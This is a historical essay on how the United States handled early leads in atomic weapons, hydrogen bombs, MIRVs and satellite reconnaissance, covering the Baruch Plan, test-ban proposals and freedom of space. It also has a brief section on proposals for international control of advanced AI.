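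The consultants proposed instead to change what counted as a violation. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would also run every activity they classed as dangerous: mining and refining, enriching uranium, making plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Uranium was essential because no other natural material can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium mattered because a reactor started with uranium can turn thorium into material for bombs.

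Under this arrangement, anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the law. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". Other governments would not have to prove a warlike purpose or wait until the ore reached a bomb factory. A secret programme would need a mine and either enrichment plants or reactors, all of them illegal and hard to conceal, and the consultants believed an effort on that scale "should be impossible to hide". They expected the warning to come early enough for other countries to respond.

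Countries could still do research and generate power in reactors that used "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would mix with another isotope to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants thought a country that diverted the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. They admitted that denaturing could be reversed with enough effort, but their critics thought they had relied on it too heavily. According to the Department of State's announcement in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), Groves called together leading Manhattan Project scientists in April to review the question. Denaturing never became the safeguard the consultants had hoped for, which weakened their distinction between safe and dangerous reactors but not the argument about mines.

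The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. It could not defend a plant against its host country, but if one government seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs. If the system collapsed, the arms race that followed would therefore start from roughly equal positions. This partly answered the commitment problem, since each side would have some protection that did not depend on the other keeping its word.

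Reaching that balance was harder, and the consultants left most of the timetable to negotiation. Acheson's committee stressed that the United States could keep making bombs after the Authority opened and would have to stop only at some later, unspecified stage. The committee estimated that the first disclosures of information might save a well-equipped country up to a year on a five-year programme. The consultants wrote that if the plan broke down partway, the United States would still be in a favourable position because it would have kept its plants.

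### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. The plan he announced on 14 June 1946 kept the Authority they had proposed but changed much else.

Baruch insisted on "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted no country to be able to veto it. The Soviet Union, as one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, could veto the Council's decisions. He also wanted the first step to be a survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones, and he left most mining and refining to private companies, which the Authority would license or inspect. Zaidi and Dafoe say this made the plan friendlier to business. It also damaged the consultants'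 warning system, because where private mines are legal, inspectors can't treat the existence of a mine as evidence of a violation and must again judge its purpose.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a plan that put disarmament first. All countries would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy those they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any. Violation would be a "crime against humanity", but each country would set the penalties in its own law. One United Nations committee would arrange exchanges of scientific information and another would see that countries kept the agreement. Both would answer to the Security Council, where the veto would remain.

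Baruch made removing the veto his main issue, though it mattered less than he believed. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war, and a Security Council veto could not stop them. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought much the same. An agreed punishment might have deterred some violators, but only if governments were prepared to fight the Soviet Union over a uranium mine. Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

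### The order of steps

The harder disagreement was over who would act first. Wallace presented the Soviet side to Truman in July 1946. He argued that Moscow had two bargaining advantages, because Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had the bombs, the factories, the bombers and bases around the world. Under Baruch's plan, he said, the Soviets would have to disclose both secrets before the Americans decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could have abandoned the process after the early stages having given up very little.

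The plan would also have put the Soviet Union in more physical danger, because a survey of Soviet mines and atomic plants would have given American war planners some of the target locations they lacked. Moscow could not have taken that information back if the talks collapsed. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans should go on making bombs through most of the process. Soviet officials also did not expect the Authority to be neutral. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised their delegation, predicted that it would "in reality, probably" be American.

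Under Gromyko's order of steps, the United States would have been the exposed side instead, because it would have destroyed its bombs within three months while knowing almost nothing about the Soviet programme and with nobody controlling the uranium. It could have built more bombs, since the plan did not require it to close its factories. But it would have had nothing left to offer in return for inspections, and Moscow would have had less reason to allow them.

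This was the commitment problem. The Soviets could not be sure that the Americans would disarm after learning their secrets, and the Americans could not be sure that the Soviets would open their country once the bombs were gone. Dividing a bargain into small, matching steps can sometimes solve this, because neither side then risks much at once. Here the steps did not match, because the United States could hand over its bombs a few at a time and replace them if the deal failed, but the Soviets could not make a location secret again after revealing it. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, add that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would probably have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their state's existence.

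At the end of December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American position, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since no system of control could work without the Soviet Union, its abstention was in effect a refusal. The Security Council sent the question back to the commission in March 1947. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, traces the talks through two more reports. In the last, in May 1948, the commission admitted it had reached a stalemate. The talks ended in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test.

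### How serious was the offer?

There is a good case that the offer was sincere and generous. No other weapon of the 1940s prompted such a far-reaching proposal, and the United States made it while it alone had the bomb. The bomb was also an important part of Western defence, and in polls in September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing its secret. The consultants plainly believed in their plan, and wrote that the monopoly could not be permanent. The United States proposed to keep its bombs until controls worked, as a cautious government would when it could not see what its rival was building.

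The opposite view is that Washington designed the plan to preserve its monopoly. The United States would have learned Soviet secrets early and kept its own bombs until late in the process. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians largely conclude that Baruch's team did not try harder for an agreement because it was content without one, believing the United States would then stay dominant for decades. The historian Shane Maddock goes further and treats the plan as a propaganda ploy. By mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating mainly so that Moscow would take the blame for failure. The United States was also secretly trying to buy up the world's high-grade uranium while proposing international ownership of uranium.

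Another argument is that American motives hardly mattered, because Stalin would have refused any version of the plan. After Hiroshima he had committed himself to building a Soviet bomb, and he objected to foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The Soviet papers in the online collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

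The case about Stalin seems the strongest, though it depends partly on a late recollection and nobody tested it with a better offer. It is compatible with the case against Baruch, since both governments may have been negotiating for show. The charge of preserving the monopoly is harder to limit to Baruch than his critics suggest, because the consultants' plan also let the United States keep making bombs during the transition. The United States built only a handful of bombs in 1946, so it could have tested Soviet intentions by pausing production and would have given up little. Instead, it exploded two bombs at Bikini that July, while the commission was meeting.

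### Why Zaidi and Dafoe think failure was overdetermined

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had several causes, each probably sufficient on its own. The order of steps and the intrusiveness of inspections were obstacles for any plan. American support was weak, partly because many officials thought that a Soviet bomb was years away and that the United States could stay ahead afterwards. Stalin did not want a deal, and quarrels over Eastern Europe and Iran were destroying what trust remained. They argue that success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, military parity, or leaders far more worried about an arms race.

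They also describe a policy that nobody was properly directing. In November 1945 Bush complained that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular". Byrnes set up the Acheson committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy out of the hands of Congress. Baruch chose friends who knew little about atomic matters as his advisers, and Truman soon regretted appointing him. Truman did not know how many bombs he had, and was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. The scientists who cared most about international control spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. Groves, normally strict about secrecy, supported publishing an official account of the bomb project, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a translation printed.

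If the negotiations would have failed anyway, this muddle did not cause the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe accept that better policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement. They also warn that this is a single case, that one large shock might have changed the result, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Their account of how officials behaved is therefore more reliable than their judgement that no realistic change would have helped.

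### What survived in later safeguards

No country handed its mines or plants to an Atomic Development Authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks nuclear material that mostly belongs to governments and companies. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept the agency's inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals. This is much closer to the inspection system the consultants rejected than to the international authority they proposed.

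Still, some of their thinking survived. The Agency tries to detect a diversion of material early enough for other countries to act, and governments still treat enrichment and plutonium separation as the most sensitive steps. The consultants' doubts also proved partly right. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the Agency was checking the sites Iraq had declared. The Agency then sought wider powers, including access to information about uranium mines. Since 2019 it has also owned a small reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which loosely resembles the stockpile proposed for the Authority.

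These arrangements became possible years after the American monopoly ended, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had large nuclear arsenals and wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

### Calls for an AI version

Some campaigners, including the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, now want a similar plan for artificial intelligence. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) to develop the most advanced AI, with governments banning such work elsewhere. Like the consultants of 1946, they would give the dangerous work to one international owner.

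The main objection is that AI is a poor fit for this kind of control. Zaidi and Dafoe, who study the Baruch Plan for its lessons about AI, listed these differences in 2021:

| | Nuclear technology, 1943–1951 | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | governments | mainly private companies |
| Secrecy | close, though the basic science was known | much of the technology public and international |
| Economic use | uncertain, in few places | already widespread, with lower barriers to entry |
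| Danger | easy to grasp | subtler and more dependent on theory |
| Preventing accidents | probably easier | probably harder, because the systems adapt |
| Verification | outsiders can observe tests; supply chain easier to control | harder |
| Strategic value | levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack | no obvious limit |

They add that the negotiators of 1946 had just lived through a catastrophic war and had seen what the bomb did to two cities, whereas a future technology may not do such visible harm before governments have to decide. Other differences favour AI, since they judge that the great powers of the 1940s had more sharply opposed interests than today's and knew less about each other.

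Verification looks like the most serious difficulty in applying the consultants' plan to AI, because the plan depended on uranium. Few people had an innocent reason to mine uranium, so a ban on private mines would have disrupted little legitimate business, and any private mine would have been a clear warning. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the advanced computer chip, but chips have many ordinary uses, so owning a large number of them is not evidence of wrongdoing. An AI authority could limit the size of computing centres, much as the consultants treated small reactors as safe, but it would have to keep lowering the limit as developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

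## Extending a lead instead of bargaining with it

When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the United States lost the monopoly it had offered to give up under the Baruch Plan. The hydrogen bomb offered a new lead, though nobody yet knew how to build one. Twenty years later the United States was ahead again with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. Some Americans wanted to propose a ban on each weapon before the Soviets had it, but the government went ahead with both. The Soviets caught up within about five years each time.

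### What the advisers recommended in 1949

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fuse. Deuterium is cheap and a designer can keep adding more, so the explosion has no natural upper limit. On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to commit as much talent and money to the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", as the first atomic bombs had needed. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee, also campaigned for it.

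The Commission put the question to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but only a full test could show whether a design worked. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort. Their report also called for more fissionable material and for atomic weapons suited to the battlefield, so they were not against nuclear weapons in general.

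They disagreed about how to renounce the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally and hoped that this example would limit future wars. They argued that if the Soviets built and used a Super anyway, the United States could do comparable damage in reply with atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop such weapons. They thought that even without inspectors, the United States would very probably detect a programme that had reached the point of a test.

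None of the four had consistently opposed the weapon. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989) shows that Fermi had been urging work on the Super since early 1947, and that Oppenheimer and Conant had supported it until a few weeks before the meeting. Fermi reluctantly concluded that the United States would have to build the bomb if the Soviets did, but Oppenheimer and Conant opposed it even in that case.

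### Truman's seven-minute meeting

Three of the five commissioners sided with the advisers. Truman then asked for a recommendation from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. On 31 January 1950 Truman met Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal for seven minutes and asked whether the Russians could build it. Everyone nodded, and he said there was then no choice. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

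McGeorge Bundy, who had served two presidents as national security adviser, argued in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, which were to build the hydrogen bomb or to renounce it alone. Bundy objected that nobody offered Truman a third option, an agreement with Moscow that neither side would test one.

Secrecy was part of the reason. George Kennan, the State Department's senior policy adviser on the question, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had, and Truman wanted to decide before a public debate could begin. Fermi and Rabi also did not lobby for their idea, and nobody asked them to elaborate on it, while the hydrogen bomb's supporters were active in Congress and the Pentagon. The failure of the Baruch Plan had made officials wary of any proposal with weaker controls. Oppenheimer warned Kennan that such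 a plan would cause too much dissent within the government to win approval in time.

### Why a test ban looked verifiable

Unlike the Baruch Plan, a ban on testing hydrogen bombs would not have required anyone to enter the Soviet Union. No government could be sure it had a working bomb until it had exploded one, and an explosion that size would spread radioactive debris through the atmosphere. American aircraft had collected debris from the first Soviet atomic test within a week. The ban would also have avoided the quarrel over who should act first, because neither side would have had to destroy a weapon or reveal the location of a plant. If one side had tested, the other could have done the same.

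The first of two weak points was that research could continue legally, so a government might prepare a bomb under cover of the ban and then test it. That government's advantage would last only until the other side tested too, which would happen sooner if both had kept up their research.

The other question was where to draw the line. The advisers who opposed the Super strongly favoured "boosted" atomic bombs, which use a little hydrogen fuel to increase the blast. In 1944 Oppenheimer had described boosting as an experimental route to the Super. A ban therefore had to either forbid boosting too or define how much fusion to allow. A limit on explosive force would not have been enough, because in November 1952 the United States tested an ordinary atomic bomb with a force of 500,000 tons of TNT, more than that of the first Soviet thermonuclear device. Negotiators might have found a workable definition,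 perhaps based on analysis of the debris, but Fermi and Rabi had not offered one.

### The attempt to postpone the first test

In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a promising design, in which an atomic bomb compresses a separate container of fusion fuel. By the spring of 1952 the United States was preparing to test it. That April the State Department appointed a panel on disarmament that included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Files*, the panel's members made Oppenheimer chairman on 6 May and asked for Bundy, then at Harvard, as their secretary, so Bundy was not a detached judge of the idea when he wrote about it thirty years later.

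The panel wanted to postpone the test and seek a mutual ban. Its members argued that a successful test would prove to Soviet scientists that the bomb was possible and give Moscow an urgent reason to match it. They also thought the West would be worse off if both sides had the weapon, because the United States and Western Europe contained more targets worth such a large bomb, and the Soviets could do more damage with their small stock of fissionable material by using it in hydrogen bombs. They considered it safe to wait because the United States was ahead in atomic bombs.

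Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan as head of policy planning at the State Department, replied that the Soviets would use a ban to catch up and then break it. He doubted that the United States could always detect violations from outside, and hoped that an American hydrogen bomb might frighten Moscow into a disarmament agreement. Acheson and the defence secretary, Robert Lovett, rejected the panel's proposal in October, and Truman never saw it. Lovett also suggested destroying the papers.

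The test, called Mike, took place in the Marshall Islands on 1 November 1952, days before a presidential election. It was the first full test of the new design (Hirsch and Mathews 1990, *The H-Bomb*). The explosion was about 500 times as powerful as the one at Nagasaki and left no trace of the island beneath it. The device weighed around 80 tons, and officials expected that usable weapons would take about eighteen months more if the test succeeded. The Soviets tested a smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and dropped a true hydrogen bomb from an aircraft in November 1955. The American lead did not produce the disarmament agreement Nitze had hoped for.

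### Was it a missed opportunity?

The historian Barton Bernstein later asked whether the United States missed a chance in 1952 to stop the hydrogen bomb. Bundy thinks the best chance came before the first test and may have been a great one, though he does not claim Stalin would have agreed.

The Soviet evidence counts heavily against Oppenheimer's hope that the Soviet Union would follow an American example of restraint. Soviet physicists were studying thermonuclear weapons in the 1940s, with some help from the spy Klaus Fuchs. In 1948 Andrei Sakharov proposed the design they tested in 1953, and the government ordered its development in February 1950, within a month of Truman's announcement. Bundy found no sign of Soviet hesitation. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken any American move to suspend work as a trick or a sign of weakness. This evidence counts somewhat less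 against a mutual ban, which did not depend on either side believing in the other's good intentions.

But Stalin had another reason to refuse. A ban would have left the United States with hundreds of atomic bombs and the Soviet Union with far fewer, and blocked the Soviets' most efficient way to narrow the gap. The proposal did remove one old objection by requiring no inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviets accepted a ban on atmospheric tests without inspectors in 1963, but by then Stalin was dead and both countries had hydrogen bombs.

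The case that the United States could safely have asked is much stronger. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York compares the two countries' tests and concludes that the advisers of 1949 were basically right. He argues that even if the Americans had done nothing until the Soviet test of 1953, they could have built an equivalent weapon in time, and their far larger atomic arsenal would have protected them meanwhile. He also thinks that without Mike, which showed the Soviets that a better design existed, they would probably have reached a true hydrogen bomb much later than 1955. He suggests that they also learned from Mike's fallout, but this is doubtful because their equipment was probably not good enough.

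Strauss thought a delay would have left the country at Moscow's mercy. Bundy calls this "almost surely nonsense" on technical grounds, but accepts that no president could have survived politically if he had held back alone and the Soviets had then succeeded. If a president had proposed a ban and the Soviets had refused, he would have escaped much of the blame, and the delay might have lasted only a few months. The United States seems to have had little to lose by proposing one.

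### MIRV and the first arms talks

A MIRVed missile carries a small manoeuvring stage that releases its warheads one at a time and changes course between releases. The United States began flight tests in August 1968. The Soviets had not yet flown a comparable system when the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. In June 1970 the United States deployed the Minuteman III, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) with three warheads.

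As with the hydrogen bomb, testing was the easiest stage to observe. Radars and ships could track a missile's warheads in flight, but satellites could count only silos, not the warheads inside each missile. A ban was therefore easiest to verify before either side had finished testing, and by 1970 the Americans were nearly done.

Each government proposed a ban that favoured its own side. The United States wanted to stop both testing and deployment, with on-site inspections. This would have kept the Soviets from testing a technology that the Americans had already tested, and Moscow was certain to refuse the inspectors. The Soviets wanted to ban production and deployment but allow tests, which would have let them catch up while Washington had no way to check compliance. The White House and the Pentagon opposed the State Department officials who favoured a ban, and neither government tried hard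 to combine the two proposals.

The SALT I agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years but set no limit on warheads. The Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. Critics attacked this gap, although Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* points out that the American figure matched the force the Pentagon had chosen long before the talks. The United States also kept a large lead in warheads and aircraft. According to the essay, the argument over launchers almost completely obscured the effect of multiple warheads.

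### The arithmetic of attacking silos

Suppose one side wants to destroy 1,000 missiles in underground silos and aims two warheads at each. If a single warhead succeeds with probability 0.7 and the two succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying a silo is

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91

The attack therefore destroys about 910 missiles and always needs 2,000 warheads. The number of missiles it uses up depends on how many warheads each one carries:

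| Warheads per missile | Missiles used | Missiles used per missile destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 667 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.2 |

An attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each uses up more missiles than it destroys, but with ten warheads on each missile it destroys more than four for each one it fires. Multiple warheads (MIRVs) also make silos more valuable targets, because destroying one missile on the ground may destroy several warheads.

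The chance of destroying a silo in a real attack would probably be lower than 0.91, because failures are not fully independent. If every warhead shared an aiming error, or if the silos were stronger than expected, the second warhead would often fail where the first had. The first explosion might also destroy the second warhead. Suppose the 0.7 combines a missile that works 80% of the time with a warhead that then succeeds 87.5% of the time. If both warheads aimed at a silo travel on the same missile, the chance of destroying it falls to about 0.79, so a planner would take them from different missiles.

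### Why larger missiles gained most

Missiles with one warhead gained relatively little from being large, because a warhead's radius of destruction grows with the cube root of its explosive force. A warhead eight times as powerful reaches only twice as far. The General Advisory Committee's 1949 estimates followed the same rule, with a bomb 1,000 times as powerful devastating about 100 times the area. Against a silo, halving a warhead's miss distance helps as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

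As guidance improved, small warheads became accurate enough to destroy silos, and a large missile could carry many of them. American designers had kept their missiles small because they could build light warheads and accurate guidance early. Soviet designers had built larger missiles to make up for cruder equipment. The heaviest Soviet missile of the 1970s, known in the West as the SS-18, could carry roughly eight tons, compared with about one ton for the Minuteman III.

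The Soviets first flew MIRVs in 1973 and began to deploy them in the middle of the decade. The United States had led in the technology, but Soviet missiles could carry more payload, and therefore more warheads. SALT I had let the Soviets keep about 300 launchers for their heaviest missiles. With ten warheads each, these missiles alone could carry 3,000, or three for every Minuteman silo, which later led Americans to fear that a Soviet attack could destroy the silos.

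### Kissinger's second thoughts

Henry Kissinger, who had directed American policy in the talks, had less to bargain with by the time he tried to limit Soviet MIRVs. In March 1974 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed limits of 1,100 MIRVed missiles for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union. Kissinger recalls in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* that he considered the margin too small, given Soviet advantages elsewhere, and asked for a wider one. Some officials in Washington had hoped to hold the Soviets to 360 MIRVed ICBMs. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the Senate never ratified, allowed each side up to 1,200 MIRVed missiles, 200 more than Brezhnev had proposed for the Soviet Union. Kissinger blames part of this failure on the political turmoil of Watergate, but he had an interest in defending his record.

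On 3 December 1974, Henry Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009). He was admitting to poor analysis, but he did not say that a MIRV ban had been possible.

### The case for MIRV

Defenders of MIRV have good arguments about the period before 1972. The Soviets were building missile defences around Moscow and might have extended them to the rest of the country. Putting several warheads on each missile was a cheap way to ensure that American retaliation would get through. It also let the United States cover more targets without building new silos while the Soviet missile force was growing quickly. Many of the new warheads were on submarines, which were hard to find, and these warheads were too small and inaccurate to threaten Soviet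 silos.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the two governments signed together with SALT I, limited missile defences so tightly that the main argument for MIRV largely disappeared. Some defenders of MIRV argue that it helped bring about the treaty by convincing Moscow that defences would fail. That may be partly true, but it does not explain why the United States kept adding warheads to its silo-based missiles after the treaty took effect.

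The Soviets might well have rejected a fair offer in 1970. They had shown little interest in a ban, and their engineers were already working on MIRVs. The American proposal did not settle the question because it demanded inspections. A halt to flight tests in 1968 or 1969 would have tested Soviet intentions better, and the United States would have given up little by it while Soviet defences were still confined to Moscow. In 1993 the United States and Russia signed a treaty to ban MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

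## Early leads in space and the rules they set

When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missiles, they relied on satellites to count each other's silos, and neither any longer disputed the other's right to photograph its territory. Nobody had established that right in 1955. An aircraft needed permission to cross another country's airspace, and no treaty fixed how high airspace reached. American officials wanted satellites to pass over every country without permission, as ships cross the high seas, and called this "freedom of space".

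### What each side was ahead in

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It weighed 83.6 kg and, according to NASA, passed over the United States twice before Radio Moscow announced it. Sputnik 2 weighed half a ton and carried a dog. The first American satellite, Explorer 1, followed on 31 January 1958 and weighed about 14 kg. Soviet engineers could launch heavier satellites because they had built their first ICBM for a warhead of several tons and used the same rocket for satellites.

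By the end of 1959 the Soviets had also launched the first probe to escape the Earth's gravity, struck the Moon and photographed its far side, as American officials noted in a policy paper in the CIA's *December 29, 1959 Meeting of the National Aeronautics and Space Council* (1959). Soviet leaders used these successes to support boasts about how many missiles they had, which American satellites later disproved.

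The United States was ahead in instruments. Six days after Sputnik, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles discussed a Soviet offer to carry American equipment on a Soviet satellite. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957), he wanted a good reason to refuse, because the American instruments were better and the United States would lose more than it gained by sharing them. Better instruments mattered most for reconnaissance. In April 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower approved removing the first scientific satellites from the list of top-priority programmes and adding two projects connected with reconnaissance, as the Office of the Historian's *Briefing Note for May 13 NSC Meeting* (1959) shows. The United States recovered its first film from orbit in August 1960, and the Soviet Union did the same in the spring of 1962, so this lead lasted less than two years.

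### The campaign for freedom of space

Eisenhower feared a surprise nuclear attack and knew very little about Soviet forces. According to Hall's *Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, a panel Eisenhower had commissioned recommended in February 1955 that the United States launch a small scientific satellite to establish freedom of space for the military satellites to follow. Hall calls the scientific programme a "stalking horse" for reconnaissance. It also had a real scientific purpose, since civilian scientists already wanted a satellite for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme running from July 1957 to December 1958.

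In May 1955, the National Security Council's *NSC 5520* turned this into policy. Officials proposed testing the principle with a satellite of 5 to 10 pounds, costing about $20 million. They had found no obstacle in international law, and were willing to launch it under international sponsorship as long as the arrangement didn't imply that the countries it passed over had to consent. They also expected the first nation to launch a satellite to gain considerable prestige, and worried about the effect on America's allies if that was the Soviet Union.

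Two months later, at the Geneva summit on 21 July, Eisenhower tried to get permission for overflight by aircraft. In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) proposed that the two countries exchange blueprints of their military establishments and photograph each other's territory from the air. Soviet leaders privately rejected the plan, later known as Open Skies, the same day, as an attempt to "accumulate target information". The objection had some merit because American planners had been short of Soviet targets for a decade, while much of what Soviet aircraft could have photographed in the United States was already public. As with the Baruch Plan, formally equal terms would have favored the United States. Eisenhower later admitted that he had known the Soviets would not accept.

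Eisenhower went ahead without permission, with two programmes that violated Soviet airspace. In early 1956 the Air Force released 516 balloons with cameras to drift across the Soviet Union, and recovered the cameras from 44 of them. Moscow protested strongly and Eisenhower stopped the launches, but that summer he approved the first flight over the country by the U-2, a spy plane that flew higher than any known fighter.

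The government was more careful about satellites. In November 1956 Quarles, then Secretary of the Air Force, ordered the service to stop work towards building its reconnaissance satellite and forbade even a mock-up without his permission. According to Hall, no military satellite was to reach orbit before a scientific one. The order stood until September 1957.

Sputnik then crossed almost every country on Earth, and Quarles told the National Security Council that nobody had protested. The Soviets could hardly claim afterwards that a satellite violated the sovereignty of the countries below it. But Sputnik carried a radio transmitter and no camera, so it set a precedent only for passing over a country, and Moscow could still argue that photographing one was different.

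### Did Washington let the Soviets go first?

The Independent's *How America's golfing president fooled them all* reports the story that Eisenhower deliberately let the Soviet Union launch a satellite first so that it would set the precedent for freedom of space, and treats it as well sourced. The historian Walter McDougall had earlier made the weaker suggestion that the administration knowingly accepted the risk of coming second because a Soviet launch would also establish that freedom.

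There is some evidence that the United States chose not to launch the first satellite. On 20 September 1956 the Army tested a Jupiter-C rocket that, according to Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space*, could have put a small payload into orbit if it had carried a working fourth stage. The government had given the satellite project to the Navy's Vanguard rocket and told the Army to stay out of it. In July 1957 the CIA's director warned Quarles in a letter that the Soviet Union would try to be first and could probably launch that year. Four days after Sputnik, Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", as NASA quotes him.

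Quarles's pleasure that a Soviet satellite went first does not show that he planned it. Bille (2018), in *no we didnt let ussr launch first*, finds no sign that anyone slowed the scientific satellite, and blames Vanguard's delays on technical trouble and rising costs. Declassified minutes show that in August 1955 Quarles nearly overturned the choice of Vanguard by arguing for an Army rocket to carry the Navy's satellite. He would have had no reason to do this if he had wanted the Soviets to launch first. Bille's claim that everyone in the administration assumed the United States would win is less convincing, since the CIA had told Quarles otherwise.

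Washington probably valued being first but would not sacrifice much for it. It refused to let the satellite interfere with military missiles, and it badly underestimated how the public would react to losing. Quarles's claim to the Council that being first had never been a major objective came only after the United States had lost. His November 1956 order held back the spy satellite so that an American scientific satellite could go first.

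### CORONA and the Soviet objection

In February 1958 Eisenhower's science adviser James Killian and Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, brought him a plan for a simpler spy satellite. According to the Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1958), it would circle the Earth three times, eject a capsule of photographs for recovery and emit no electronic signals. This became CORONA, which the CIA and the Air Force ran together and disguised as a research programme called Discoverer. The first dozen attempts failed. On 19 August 1960 an aircraft caught a capsule of film descending by parachute over the Pacific. The film showed more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights had. Less than four months earlier, the Soviets had shot down a U-2 and forced Eisenhower to end those flights.

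The Soviet government at first seemed not to mind spy satellites. Nikita Khrushchev reportedly told Charles de Gaulle in May 1960 that he objected to aircraft flying over his country but that anyone was free to photograph it from orbit. In June 1962, however, the Soviet delegation to the United Nations proposed a declaration of principles for space that would have made spying by satellite illegitimate. American delegates answered that observing a country from space was as lawful as observing its coast from the high seas. They also refused to distinguish military from peaceful satellites, since the same camera could serve both purposes.

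Washington supported this argument by no longer announcing what its military satellites were for. *Secret Spacecraft* (Richelson, 2007) describes how the government kept the reconnaissance programme wholly secret through the 1960s and most of the 1970s. Secrecy protected the cameras and spared Soviet leaders a public humiliation that might have forced them to respond.

In September 1963 the Soviet delegation dropped its demand. The usual explanation is that the Soviet Union now had its own spy satellites and wanted to keep using them. This is probably the main reason, but it does not fit the timing perfectly, because the first Soviet spy satellite had returned from orbit weeks before the delegation made the demand. It may have taken another year of good photographs to change the policy. Relations had also improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviets had no tested weapon for destroying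 satellites, so holding out would have gained them little.

Of the leads so far, the American lead in reconnaissance comes closest to a temporary advantage that was used to secure a lasting rule. The lead was gone by 1962, but satellites still cross every country without permission. It is harder to tell how much American policy contributed to this. Sputnik set the precedent for passing over other countries, and the Soviets had a reason to accept photography from space once they had their own camera satellites. American restraint mainly kept the issue from becoming a public confrontation before then.

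### The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit

On 17 October 1963 the General Assembly called on all states not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. Both superpowers had already said they did not intend to. The resolution was not legally binding, which spared President John F. Kennedy another fight in the Senate so soon after that summer's partial ban on nuclear tests.

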